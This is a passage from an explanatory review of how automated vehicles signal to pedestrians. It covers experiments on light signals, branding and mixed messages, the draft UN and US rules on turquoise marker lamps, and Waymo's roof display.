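In the first failure, 19 of 53 people were on the road (36 per cent, though the abstract gives 35). Not all of them were hit, because the count includes people who had only just stepped off the kerb. In the 12 earlier trials in which the car drove past with its light off, only four of these participants had ever been on the road as it passed. Most of the 19 were therefore on the road because of the light, not general carelessness.

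Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested seven people besides these 53 but excluded them for repeatedly walking in front of cars that weren't stopping. Some did so in most of the trials where the car didn't stop. Excluding them makes the group look more careful in the trials without a light, but the researchers report that the results were much the same with everyone included.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues conclude that people are prone to misusing a signal after repeated exposure to it. The danger is real, but the experiment can't show that repetition caused it. Participants had read at the start that the light meant the car was giving way, and some might have stepped out on the first encounter because they believed the instructions. The signal never failed on a first encounter, so the experiment didn't test this. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to vary both the explanation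 and how many times the signal is correct before it fails.

After the first failure, participants' trust in the car fell to about 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, then recovered almost at once when the signal worked again. In the group with the early light, their trust stayed slightly but reliably lower than before the failure. Both groups waited longer before entering the road. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* separates excessive trust, an attitude, from excessive reliance, a behaviour. The distinction is useful here because most people changed their behaviour even though their trust soon recovered.

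Five of the people with the late light were on the road during the second failure, but nobody with the early light was. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people with the early light learned to wait and check that the car was slowing, while those with the late light had too little time to check and still benefit from the signal. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on five people.

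Such a failure can happen even when the lamp works, because a pedestrian may respond to a correct signal meant for somebody else. The car park display that Liu and Hirayama tested reduces this risk because it appears only after the car has stopped, but this means it cannot help anyone decide while the car is approaching.

### Which advantages of familiarity last

People don't have to work out what a familiar signal means. This advantage over a new signal can fade once a pedestrian has encountered the new one a handful of times or had it briefly explained. Some of the advantage always remains across a city, because there are always children, visitors and people who rarely meet automated vehicles. If a new signal takes seven encounters to learn, each of these people has to go through those encounters, possibly in traffic.

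Other advantages may last, but they don't necessarily come from familiarity. At Leeds, the headlights still had a large advantage over the band in the last block of crossings. More practice might have removed that advantage, or it might have persisted because the headlights were more conspicuous. Researchers could make a new signal brighter or give it a more recognisable shape without copying an existing one.

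People's caution towards an unfamiliar light can also fade once they know what it means. A fair comparison of the risks of headlights and a light band would therefore need participants who understand both signals equally well.

All these experiments compress learning into a short time. Participants in the simulator saw 18 truthful signals in less than an hour, while a pedestrian in a city with few automated vehicles might need months to see as many. Even the five-day study by Joisten and colleagues can't show how well people remember a signal, because the researchers explained it again at every session. A better test of memory would bring people back after several weeks without explaining the signal again.

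New signals are also harder to learn on the street. In most of these experiments, people saw one version of a signal on a single car and were usually expecting a car to arrive. In everyday traffic, pedestrians may be looking at a bus, talking to a friend or watching several vehicles with different lights. A signal may lose some of its effect as people get used to it, as the third brake light did, so good results from the first hour of use may not last.

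Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching people that a signal may be meant for another pedestrian. This is more useful than telling them that a light means the car is giving way, but harder to remember at the kerb. Pedestrians, unlike drivers, don't have to pass a test before using the road alone, so even a good public campaign would leave some of them to learn by encountering the cars.

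## When every manufacturer uses its own signal

A pedestrian who has learned one manufacturer's light signal may have to learn the next manufacturer's from scratch. If a signal takes seven encounters to learn and five manufacturers each use a different one, learning them all takes 35 encounters, unless knowing one design helps with another. Different designs could also contradict each other, as carmakers' concepts already do in their use of green and red. Manufacturers still have a commercial reason to want their own designs, because they express their brands partly through the front of the car, especially the grille and emblem.

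### How far a brand can reshape a symbol

In chapter 5 of her dissertation, Wesseling tested how much a manufacturer can restyle a walking figure before people stop recognising it. In online sessions guided by an investigator, she showed videos to 125 people in China and 125 in Germany. In the videos, as in her headset experiment, an automated vehicle braked to a stop at a crosswalk in a virtual Beijing or Berlin. A display in its grille showed a pedestrian symbol, which Wesseling intended to mean "I am aware of you".

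The display had five versions, ranging from a plain figure to one built entirely from diamonds, which represented the kind of shape that a carmaker repeats across its models. Participants saw all five versions in random order, along with some videos in which the car drove on. The table gives their average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, for how well they recognised the figure as a pedestrian and whether it would make them feel safer.

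| Branding | Recognition, China | Recognition, Germany | Feeling safer, both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.11 | 6.37 | 5.92 |
| Light | 5.94 | 5.52 | 5.54 |
| Medium | 5.74 | 5.00 | 5.19 |
| High | 4.95 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Very high | 5.00 | 4.46 | 4.53 |

German participants gave reliably lower ratings on every measure with even the lightest branding, while Chinese participants' ratings did not reliably drop until the branding reached the medium level. Ratings of clarity and comfort followed much the same pattern. Even the most heavily branded figures scored above the middle of the scale, so most people could probably still recognize them as pedestrians.

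Branding did not reliably affect how long people took to decide to cross, and Wesseling infers that it would not disrupt traffic. Her experiment is a weak test of this because the car took about nine seconds to stop and then stayed where it was, so participants had no reason to hurry. Chinese participants took 14 seconds on average, by which time the car had been stationary for about five seconds, so the figure could add little information. Germans took 7.5 seconds, when the car was already close to stopping. The comparison also didn't include a car without a display, so it can't show whether even the plain figure helped people decide.

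Wesseling did the research at Volkswagen in collaboration with Delft University of Technology, and has worked full-time for the company since December 2022. Volkswagen printed the dissertation, which includes a notice that its conclusions are not necessarily the company's. The study's main recommendation is to avoid branding the signals, which counts in the study's favour because carmakers benefit from being free to brand them.

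Her advice on exceptions is more doubtful. She writes that the German results rule out branding, but also suggests that manufacturers could use light branding in both countries if they accept slightly worse ratings. She adds that they could switch it off in dangerous situations. Pedestrians would then see two versions of the signal on the same car, though the version for dangerous situations would be easier to recognise.

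The experiment tested one imaginary brand and one way of expressing it. A manufacturer could instead leave the figure unchanged and put its brand into a frame or an opening animation, which might do less harm. Every version was a picture of a pedestrian with the same meaning, so the study shows what happens when a symbol becomes harder to recognise. It did not test what happens when two manufacturers' signals conflict.

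### Different messages in neighbouring lanes

In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) showed people cars with different messages at the same time. The 45 participants, aged 20 to 28, wore headsets and used a controller to move a virtual pedestrian across two lanes of automated vehicles. The cars travelled at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart, and only one lane gave way in each trial.

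Cars in each lane displayed an instruction ("walk" or "stop"), a vehicle-state message ("braking" or "driving") or nothing, and each participant saw all nine combinations twice. The words were always the same colour, so the experiment mixed types of message, not brands, but it shows whether people cope better when neighbouring cars use the same type.

When cars in only one lane had displays, people waited 7.6 to 9.5 seconds before crossing, compared with 11.7 seconds when no car had one. They waited longer than that when cars in both lanes had displays. The table also gives the average safety margin in the near lane, the time between the pedestrian leaving a car's path and the car arriving there.

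| Near lane | Far lane | Wait | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | No display | 11.7 s | 2.63 s |
| Vehicle state | Vehicle state | 15.0 s | 1.61 s |
| Instruction | Instruction | 13.6 s | 1.91 s |
| Vehicle state | Instruction | 14.2 s | 1.21 s |
| Instruction | Vehicle state | 13.4 s | 1.42 s |

Mixing the two types did not make people wait longer. The delay seems to have come from having two displays to read, which people would still have to do if the designs were the same. Both mixed pairs had smaller safety margins than either matched pair, which gives stronger support for standardisation than the waiting times do. They averaged less than 1.5 seconds, the level below which Ye and colleagues count a serious conflict.

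This is the most direct evidence here that inconsistent messages can make crossing more dangerous, but it isn't strong. In a second analysis, Ye and colleagues counted only serious conflicts and adjusted for differences in waiting, gaze and personal background. Its coefficients imply that one mixed pair was the riskiest of the four, while the other mixed pair's risk fell between those of the two matched pairs. The first analysis also made many comparisons without correcting for their number, which makes chance findings more likely.

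Displays on cars in the far lane also drew people's attention before they had crossed the near lane. When the near cars had no display, participants spent 17 per cent of their looking time on the far cars if those cars also had none, 27 per cent if they displayed an instruction and 34 per cent if they displayed a vehicle-state message. Looking more at the far cars was associated with more serious conflicts in the near lane, but looking more at their displays was associated with fewer conflicts in the far lane, so this attention was not simply a distraction.

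### Cars that coordinate their signals

Cars can avoid contradictory signals by exchanging information before they display anything. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* compared this approach with independent signals on a virtual street with one lane in each direction. In the independent version, each automated vehicle projected its own green zebra crossing once it had stopped. In the coordinated version, one car projected the crossing for all of them, and its red stripes turned green once both lanes were safe.

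An automated vehicle in the near lane always stopped. In the far lane, an automated vehicle stopped, a human driver stopped, or no vehicle stopped. The 32 participants had 96 chances to cross under each condition and chose not to cross in a few cases.

| Signals | Collisions | Average time before setting off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 12.8 s |
| Independent | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Coordinated | 12 | 12.2 s |

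The differences in collisions could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that coordination made crossing more dangerous or that it had any benefit. People did feel safer with either kind of signal than with none. The virtual cars had no emergency braking, which would have prevented some of the collisions on a real road.

All 29 collisions happened in the far lane. In interviews, participants attributed 13 of them to misjudging the distance or the time they needed, 10 to assuming that the cars would stop or slow down, and three to taking a risk or not wanting to rush. Only three came from misreading a signal, all with the independent version, when people thought a green crossing for one lane applied to the whole street.

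One of those three people had read about the coordinated version beforehand and assumed that the independent cars were connected too. Both systems used a green crossing, but in one it covered both lanes and in the other only the nearest. Advocates of standardisation fear this kind of mistake, though it happened to only one person. It also suggests that two similar signals with different meanings may be more dangerous than two that look completely different, because people have no reason to suspect that the meanings differ.

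Coordination created other problems. When no car in the far lane stopped, the crossing stayed red even during gaps long enough to walk through. The same might happen if the cars had a poor connection. Some people waited, while others ignored the colour because the car in front of them had stopped and they could see a zebra crossing. A few who knew that the cars were connected expected them all to stop together, and trusted the system less when one drove on. To set a common standard for such a system, manufacturers would therefore have to agree on its appearance, what information cars exchange, when cars may signal that it is safe to cross and how the system accounts for human drivers.

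Researchers have proposed moving the signal off the car, for example to lights in the kerb or to a pedestrian's phone or augmented-reality glasses. This would give the pedestrian a single message whatever the make of the cars. But the kerb lights would need sensors that detect every approaching vehicle, and the personal devices would help only people who carry them.

### One light for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

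Even a single manufacturer may want to use several signals, because different road users need different information. Wesseling, for instance, recommends a walking figure for pedestrians and road markings for drivers. One car could then show several messages at a busy junction.

In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite approach, a pulsing cyan light band that was the same for everyone and visible from all sides. Forty people aged 21 to 30 each took part as a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver in virtual reality. Nobody told them what the light meant. An automated vehicle gave way to them in every scene, and it used the light band in half of the trials.

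The band improved ratings in all three roles (pedestrian, cyclist and driver). Perceived safety, on a scale from −3 to +3, averaged 1.62 with the band and 0.64 without it. Trust averaged 3.72 out of 5 with the band and 2.97 without. Participants also found the situations less mentally demanding with the band. The benefit did not differ reliably between roles on any of these three measures.

The band affected their behaviour less consistently. With the band, drivers entered the junction after an average of 13.8 seconds, 1.3 seconds sooner than without it. The priority rules had left each of three vehicles waiting for another, so a signal could help break the deadlock. Cyclists, who had priority over a car about to turn across their path, entered 1.4 seconds later with the band, perhaps because they were looking at the light and trying to work out what it meant. The band had no reliable effect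 on when pedestrians stepped into the road, which agrees with its weak effect on first encounters in the Leeds simulator.

Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups and that this would make standardisation easier. Their results support the first conclusion, but only for people's impressions. The experiment compared the band only with no signal, so it doesn't show that one design is better than several.

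The experiment also had only one real road user at a time. At the deadlocked junction, the band was visible to the participant and to another driver waiting on the right. A real driver there could have taken the same light as an invitation and moved off at the same time as the participant. Making the band identical on every car would not prevent this.

### One street, two cars

Suppose a woman wants to cross a street with two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide. A car in the near lane stops and signals that it is giving way. A car in the far lane, driven by a person or an automated system, is travelling at 50 km/h and is not giving way.

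At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, she needs 2.5 seconds to cross each lane. The far car covers about 35 metres in that time. If it is between 35 and 70 metres away when she steps off the kerb, it will reach her path while she is in its lane. A signal on the far car would have to be legible at up to 70 metres to warn her before she sets off. In the Leeds simulator, people did not notice even flashing headlights until the car was about 31 metres away. Real lamps may be visible from further away, but the near car could block her view.

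Half the trials by Ye and colleagues resembled this situation, though the cars were much slower. The researchers counted participants as misled if they looked at and waited for the far cars less than a threshold based on trials in which the near cars had no display. The table shows the results for trials in which the near car gave way and the far car did not.

| Near car | Far car | Participants counted as misled |
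|---|---|---|
| "Walk" | No display | 19 of 45 (42%) |
| "Walk" | "Driving" | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| "Walk" | "Stop" | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| "Braking" | No display | 7 of 45 (16%) |
| "Braking" | "Driving" | 13 of 45 (29%) |
| "Braking" | "Stop" | 14 of 45 (31%) |

If the woman sees "walk" on the near car, it matters most whether the far car displays anything, and it makes practically no difference whether the far car uses the same type of message. Even if all manufacturers adopted the same "walk" display, she would still face the most misleading combination in the table whenever the far car was an ordinary one. This will happen often as long as most cars have human drivers and no display.

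When the far car had no display, vehicle-state messages misled fewer people than instructions did, as one would expect from messages that don't tell anybody to cross. When the far car had a display, they misled more. It's hard to see why "braking" beside "driving" should be more confusing than "walk" beside "driving". The researchers inferred confusion from short looks and short waits, not from collisions or from what people said, so some participants who seemed confused may have understood the far car at a glance.

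When the far car gave way and the near one did not, matching the message types could even be worse than mixing them. With "walk" on the far car, the researchers counted 21 of 45 people as misled if the near car displayed "stop", but only 4 if it displayed "driving". The ambiguity of "stop" may explain this, though it would not explain why the same word seemed to work on the far car. A common standard that used an ambiguous word would repeat the problem on every vehicle. Participants rated instructions as more useful and more satisfying than vehicle-state messages, so a standard based on their preferences could well have included "stop".

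A common design would help most if both cars had displays that followed different rules. Suppose the near car shows green when it gives way and the far car shows green when it is driving on. The woman sees two green lights and has to know both manufacturers' rules to tell which car is giving way. If all cars followed one rule, she could apply what she had learned from any of them, and she would know what a car that is not stopping looks like. Robotaxis on the road already differ in what they display, so this example is plausible.

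None of these experiments showed participants two manufacturers' signals with conflicting rules. The argument for a common design is therefore mainly an inference from how people learn signals, with some support from the smaller safety margins for mixed messages and from the participant who misread the green crossing. Researchers could test it directly by teaching people one manufacturer's light, then having them cross between cars with that light and cars on which the same light means something else.

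With a common design, the near car's signal would still cover only its own lane. The design would not help the woman judge the far car's speed, correct a belief that automated vehicles always stop, show which of several people a signal is for, or reduce the number of displays she has to read. Wesseling suggests leaving displays off when a car's movement already makes its intention clear, which would reduce the clutter. But if the far car is plainly driving on and so shows nothing while the near car displays "walk", she faces the most misleading combination in the table.

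## The turquoise lamp that shows a car is driving itself

The marker lamp, which glows steadily in turquoise while a car drives itself, is closer to becoming law than any other novel signal. Standards writers call the colour blue-green, and American regulators call it cyan. In one week of October 2026, lighting experts at the UN in Geneva discussed the first draft of a regulation on these lamps, and the American road safety agency proposed its own rules.

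The idea dates back to at least 2011. Smith recalls in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* that Nevada debated a special external signal that year, while writing its first rules on automated driving. Bruce Breslow, who headed the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, called it the "Bresbulb".

A marker lamp avoids many of the problems with other signals. It isn't an instruction to cross, and the car can switch it on without detecting a pedestrian. But people at the kerb mainly want to know whether the car will stop, and the lamp looks the same either way.

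### Why turquoise

Vehicles, traffic lights and emergency services already use red, amber, green, white and blue lights. Mercedes-Benz's *Automated driving in Germany* (2025) gives two reasons for choosing turquoise: people are less likely to confuse it with an existing light, and they can see it quickly and reliably. It adds that turquoise did better than other colours in tests with volunteers, but gives no figures.

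Some people take shades of blue-green for green, so turquoise isn't necessarily neutral, even if it is unused. In October 2026 the European Commission and the Netherlands expressed reservations about the colour, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows the UN's vehicle-regulation bodies. They suggested consulting the UN forum on road traffic safety, which also deals with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. They may have suggested this because the lamps could conflict with the convention, which GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVSR* lists among the open questions in April 2026.

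Turquoise is also useful only if cars that aren't driving themselves don't use it. In a Chinese shopping centre, Smith saw cars from more than one manufacturer with turquoise lamps beside the headlights, along the bumper or in the mirrors. These cars had only driver-support features, so a person still had to watch the road. If such lamps spread, a police officer who sees somebody asleep in a turquoise-lit car won't know whether that person should be driving. Smith was giving an early warning, having seen the cars in showrooms and hardly noticed any on the road.

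Kelley Blue Book, an American car-buying guide, mistakenly reported that the lamps were for all cars with driver-assistance systems. They are only for cars that perform the whole driving task.

### From a recommendation to test permits

SAE International specified the lamp in its recommended practice J3134, issued in May 2019. The revised edition, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), gives guidelines for the lamp's use, performance, installation, activation and switching.

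According to the California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024), the state's permit for Mercedes-Benz required the lamps to meet the 2019 edition of SAE's recommendations for performance, colour, materials, mounting height and activation. The permit covered only test cars that Mercedes-Benz owned, with one of its employees in the driver's seat. Except in stationary tests and demonstrations, the lamps could come on only while the company's Drive Pilot system was engaged. Mercedes-Benz had to disable them if the permit lapsed without a change in the law.

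Nevada went further with a permit that, according to Electrek (2023), allowed the lamps on production cars, beginning with the 2026 Mercedes-Benz EQS, until the law changed. In March 2025, Germany granted test vehicles a nationwide exemption until July 2028. Mercedes-Benz hopes the German tests will help shape the rules for production cars, and says it wants to establish turquoise as the colour of automated driving.

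California granted its permit specifically to study how other road users interact with the lamps. Researchers can't learn much about pedestrians from these cars, though, because Drive Pilot is mainly for motorways, where nobody should be crossing on foot. In Germany it works in the right-hand lane at up to 95 km/h.

The lamp is more clearly useful to the police. When Drive Pilot is engaged, California doesn't count the person behind the wheel as the driver, and several of the state's rules for drivers no longer apply to them. An officer who sees that person watching a film needs to know whether Drive Pilot is on, and can easily tell from a turquoise lamp on the outside of the car.

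### The draft UN regulation

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes rules that many countries apply to new vehicles. If one participating country approves a vehicle part under a UN regulation, the others generally have to accept that approval. The forum leaves the details of lighting to a group of experts who meet in Geneva in April and October.

In April 2019 these experts could not agree whether automated vehicles needed special signals for safety. The task force they had set up to study the question had not answered it either, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AVSR Task Force status report* (2019).

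In November 2022, governments at the World Forum endorsed a compromise recommended by the UN experts on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV recommendations on AV external signalling* (2022) describes. The experts advised against requiring extra lamps everywhere, but recommended uniform rules for a status lamp in case a country wanted one. They also thought existing lamps might be enough to show that an automated vehicle was bringing itself to a safe stop after a problem. The carmakers' international association, OICA, was uneasy about letting each country, or even each state within a country, decide whether to require, allow or forbid the status lamp.

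In April 2025 the lighting group's chair encouraged the task force to draft a separate regulation, as UNECE's *Report of the Working Party on Lighting and Light-Signalling* (2025) notes. By October, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVSR* (2025), the chair, France, Japan and the parts suppliers' association wanted the lamp to be visible from all sides so that pedestrians and other road users could see it, as well as the police.

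The specifications followed in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) gives the front lamps a range of 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 at night. GTB, an international group of lighting experts, later pointed out that a daytime running lamp must reach at least 400 candela. Even the brightest permitted marker lamp would therefore be weaker than the dimmest daytime running lamp. It may be bright enough for an officer following a car, but a pedestrian may not notice it until the car is close.

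At the October 2026 session, Japan wanted to finish the draft without delay, but the experts still had to settle the lamp's position, viewing angles and changes in brightness, and which vehicles should have it. They plan to consider an official document at their next session. Proposals they adopted in April 2025 went to the World Forum that November. On the same timetable, the lamp regulation would not reach a vote before late 2027.

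Japan had hoped to have it ready alongside the UN's general rules on automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of regulation screening for applicability to ADS vehicles* shows that the task force was still working on the lamps when those rules went to the World Forum in June 2026.

### The American proposal and China

On 23 October 2026, without waiting for regulators in Geneva, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed adding marker lamps to FMVSS 108, the federal lighting standard. The proposal, outlined in EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026), would also update the standard for vehicles without manual controls. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, complains that it suits Tesla, whose Cybercab has no steering wheel. The lamp rules themselves favour no particular company,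 because the lamps would be optional for every manufacturer.

The table compares the American proposal with the UN draft. The height in the UN column comes from the June specifications.

| | UN draft | American proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Blue-green | Cyan |
| Compulsory | Each country decides | No |
| Lamps | Front and rear, plus sides on some vehicles | Four to eight |
| Lowest position | 25 cm above the ground | 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground |
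| Brightness | Variation still under discussion | Steady |
| When it comes on | Automatically, when the system is driving | When nobody has to watch the road |

The UN and American specifications are similar enough for one lamp to meet both, although a lamp mounted 30 cm above the ground would meet only the UN's. NHTSA will accept comments for 30 days after formal publication, then decide whether to make the rule final. Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, notes that a driverless car without the lamps would still be legal.

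China has been working towards the same colour. GlobalAutoRegs' *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps* (2023) records that German and OICA experts demonstrated a test vehicle in Geneva in October 2023. Its blue-green lamps followed both SAE's recommendation and a Chinese draft standard. Chinese experts have also proposed changes to the UN texts, so the main car markets seem likely to agree on turquoise if Europe's reservations can be overcome.

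They are much less likely to agree on who must use it. Under the UN draft, the lamps would come on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that forbid them, so a self-driving lorry's lamps could switch off as it crossed a border. Pedestrians could still take a lit lamp to mean that a vehicle was driving itself, provided that nobody misused the colour. But they couldn't tell from an unlit lamp whether a person was driving, because the vehicle might have no lamps or might be in a country that doesn't allow them.

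Trailers are another problem. GTB has proposed foldable reflective markers for lorry trailers (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The markers need no electricity, so they would work with any trailer, but somebody would presumably have to fold them away when a human driver took over.

### How lighting law limits other signals

Most external interfaces are much harder to legalise than a marker lamp. In the United States, FMVSS 108 specifies the colours of required lamps and forbids any additional lamp that would make them less effective. This leaves some room for new signals, but state law can be stricter. Mercedes-Benz needed an exemption from two sections of California's vehicle code before it could use turquoise lamps there.

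UN Regulation No. 48, which covers the installation of lamps, may soon become stricter. The lighting group has discussed a principle that it calls "prohibited if not allowed". A vehicle could not get approval under the regulation if it had any lamp or lighting function that the regulation doesn't mention, except for certain warning lamps and officially recognised new technologies. Driving Vision News (2025) reports that OICA asked for several more exceptions in October 2025 and that a working group is still considering the matter.

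If governments adopt this principle, a carmaker could not add a pulsing light band until the rules specifically allowed it, even if the carmaker argued that the band did no harm. The group's chair thought a factory-fitted lamp should not invalidate a vehicle's approval if software had disabled it, so a manufacturer might be able to sell the same car everywhere and turn the band off where it was illegal.

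The experts examine even small additions closely. In April 2025 they could not agree on how to exempt small illuminated logos from a proposed ban on logos in certain lamps, or on whether to measure a logo by its area or by the height of its letters. Germany withdrew its proposal. A carmaker wanting a branded signal for pedestrians would probably face a longer argument.

Regulators accept some new signals more readily than others, as their responses to road projections show. UN Regulation No. 149 allows only white, which already excludes the green crossings in several concepts. In April 2025 the lighting group adopted a proposal to let vehicles project a pattern onto the road while reversing, though one expert thought the evidence of a safety benefit was too weak. Projections that accompany a turn indicator met more resistance. The British expert said any faults in turn indicators should be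 fixed in the compulsory lamps, not by adding optional ones.

A year later the discussion was still going on, and representatives of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users had raised concerns, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Lighting and Light-signalling* (2026). GTB replied with a survey of road users' associations and independent research from six countries, which it said confirmed the safety benefits and showed no confusion. Both kinds of projection extend signals that people already know. A zebra crossing projected by a car would signal something new, that it is safe to walk there, so regulators would have reason to demand stronger evidence.

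ISO's guidance in TR 23049, a 2018 technical report, and PAS 23735, a 2025 specification, doesn't override any of these rules. A signal that agrees with the vehicle's motion, as the 2025 document advises, could still come from an illegal lamp.

### Whether people should be told

Many people seem to want automated vehicles to be identifiable. In China's 2026 survey of 4,865 people in 26 provinces, 83.6 per cent supported fitting marker lamps, but only 26.1 per cent accepted that cars might cost more as a result.

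The survey also asked road users how they would react to an automated vehicle. About 72 per cent of pedestrians said they would hesitate, 78 per cent of cyclists agreed that they would slow down, and 64 per cent of drivers agreed that they would change lanes to keep away. Supporters of the lamps can cite these answers as evidence that people would be more careful, although pedestrians gain nothing by hesitating in front of a stopped car, and unnecessary lane changes can cause crashes. People may also react differently from how they expect to.

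The behavioural evidence is limited. In the virtual-reality experiment by Lau and colleagues, all the unsafe crossings happened with the false yielding signal, which suggests that a status signal is less likely to mislead people than a yielding signal. The experiment doesn't show that the status signal made anyone safer, because nobody crossed unsafely without a signal either.

The hidden-driver studies found that, without a label, many people would not know a car was automated. This may matter little at the kerb, because pedestrians rarely rely on a driver's wave. In September 2026, Japan's traffic safety laboratory argued for the lamps on grounds other than safer crossings. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), the lamps would improve social acceptance, help with traffic management and enforcement, and make it easier for emergency vehicles to get through.

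OICA opposes making the lamps compulsory. In its April 2026 position paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R48*, it argues that nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit in real traffic. It warns that the lamps could make vehicles targets for violence and help thieves find lorries to rob. It also raises concerns about child safeguarding, cyberattacks and counterfeit lamps. A thief might prefer a lorry with nobody in the cab, and a driver who wanted to use a phone might fit a counterfeit lamp to deceive the police.

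Carmakers have an interest in avoiding new obligations, but they disagree about the lamp, as Mercedes-Benz's campaign for turquoise shows. OICA is right that evidence from real traffic is lacking, but such evidence will be hard to obtain while most of the approved lamps are on motorway test cars.

Some evidence supports the fear of harassment. Tran and colleagues cite field studies in which people honked at automated vehicles or deliberately interfered with them, which researchers call "griefing". Some of these people may have been testing whether the car would stop, and others may simply have been hostile. China's survey found a tendency towards caution instead, but few people would admit in a questionnaire that they planned to interfere with a car deliberately.

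These incidents show that some people provoke vehicles they believe to be automated, but not how much a small lamp would add to the problem. Many robotaxis already have conspicuous sensors and company logos, so a lamp would reveal little new. It would reveal more on a private car or lorry that otherwise looks ordinary. The police most need the information for these vehicles, but a compulsory lamp would also add the most risk to them.

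A government could reduce that risk by requiring lamps only at the rear, where a police car usually follows. But this would help pedestrians even less, because someone deciding whether to cross usually sees the front of an approaching car. The UN draft has lamps at both ends, and the supporters of all-round visibility probably wouldn't accept lamps only at the rear.

### What happens to the pulsing light band

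The marker lamp could also complicate the design of yielding signals, because many designers have chosen the same colour for them. If regulators reserve cyan for a steady lamp that means "this car is driving itself", a pulsing cyan band that means "this car is giving way" would differ from it only in rhythm, which some people already find hard to see.

Both the American proposal and Japan's recommendation specify a steady lamp. In April 2026 the UN task force was still asking whether to permit pulsing, and the October session left open whether the lamp's brightness could change. A ban on pulsing would keep the marker lamp's meaning simple. But any light that signals yielding would then probably need a different colour, and most of the obvious colours already have other meanings.

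The colour seems to suit its new role, since participants in the 2019 Leeds study associated the slow cyan band most strongly with automated driving. But they were matching signals to messages from a short list, so they might not have guessed this meaning on the street.

Other researchers continue to use cyan for yielding. A Korean government project presented to the task force in September 2026 combined projections with displays on the vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), pedestrians decided 3.64 seconds faster with the projections, and everyone decided to cross when the car displayed a yielding message. This is a larger benefit than any marker lamp is likely to bring, but a wrong message would be dangerous if everyone acted on it. Participants preferred cyan text to symbols. On a road with both marker lamps and these displays, pedestrians would see cyan on every car that was driving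 itself and would still have to read the words to learn which cars were stopping.

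## What robotaxis on the road display

Robotaxi companies have put their own signals on public roads without waiting for regulators to agree on any. Most of these signals are much plainer than the concepts carmakers presented in the 2010s. The best documented is a display on the roof of Waymo's taxis.

### Waymo's roof display

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a patent filed in 2013, covers a physical signalling device, an electronic sign, lights and a speaker, any of which could announce what the car was going to do. According to The Verge's *How will driverless cars ‘talk’ to pedestrians?* (2023), the company's patent filings also included a robotic hand for gestures and robotic eyes to show pedestrians that the car had seen them.

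*AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (Axios, 2018) reported that Waymo's cars still had no special signals by late 2018. Ford was trying out a blinking screen above the windscreen, and Uber was considering flashing lights, sounds and projections.

The display Waymo eventually built was for its customers. The company added moving LEDs to the dome that houses the car's roof sensors, so that riders could tell which of several waiting cars was theirs (Waymo, 2020). From 2021, riders could choose two coloured letters, which Waymo first showed on a dashboard screen (Waymo, 2021). A year later, the letters appeared on the dome of its Jaguars, while its older Chryslers still used the dashboard (Waymo, 2022).

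Messages for other road users appeared in 2023. In May, Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) described icons of a rider getting in or out, which warn cyclists and others that a door may open. In October, The Verge reported two more messages, shown when the car gives way to a pedestrian. People in front of the car see grey and white rectangles that shift across the display. Drivers behind see a yellow pedestrian symbol, so they know why the car has stopped.

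All these messages were still in use in January 2026, when Waymo filed an updated safety plan with a California regulator. The table combines that plan, Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), with the earlier announcements.

| Message | Intended for | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Rider's two letters | The customer | The car is at the pickup point and ready to board |
| Boarding icon | Road users behind | The car is waiting for its rider |
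| Exit icon | Road users on all four sides | A rider is getting out |
| Yielding signal | Pedestrians in front, drivers behind | The car is giving way to a pedestrian |

Three of the four messages are about picking up and dropping off customers. The messages seem to have changed little since 2023, although the vehicle has. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (May 2026) announced the first public rides in the Ojai, an electric vehicle with wide doors and a flat floor. It describes the cabin in detail but not the outside display. The January plan applies to both vehicles, though its pictures of the letters and the yielding signal show the Jaguar. By May, Waymo had completed more than 20 million driverless trips in at least 11 cities, so more people have probably seen its display than any other external interface.

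Waymo's cars also use sound. Riders can make their car chime or honk to help them find it, and staff can play recorded messages through its outside speakers. One message politely instructs people to back up, saying that the car needs more space. Tran and colleagues report that Waymo's cars gained legally required reversing beeps in 2025.

### A signal for a car that has already stopped

Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of user experience, explained the thinking behind the yielding signal in a May 2025 talk, *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo* (Institute of Design, 2025). Waymo mostly relies on motion cues, such as nudging the car forward at a four-way stop to show that it is about to take its turn.

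Waymo found a gap in this approach in San Francisco, where its cars met about 30 times as many pedestrians and cyclists as in Phoenix. Its researchers asked pedestrians to rate their encounters with the cars. People were unsure what to do when a car had stopped or was about to stop, because they no longer had any movement to go by. They stood at the corner wondering whether the car had detected them.

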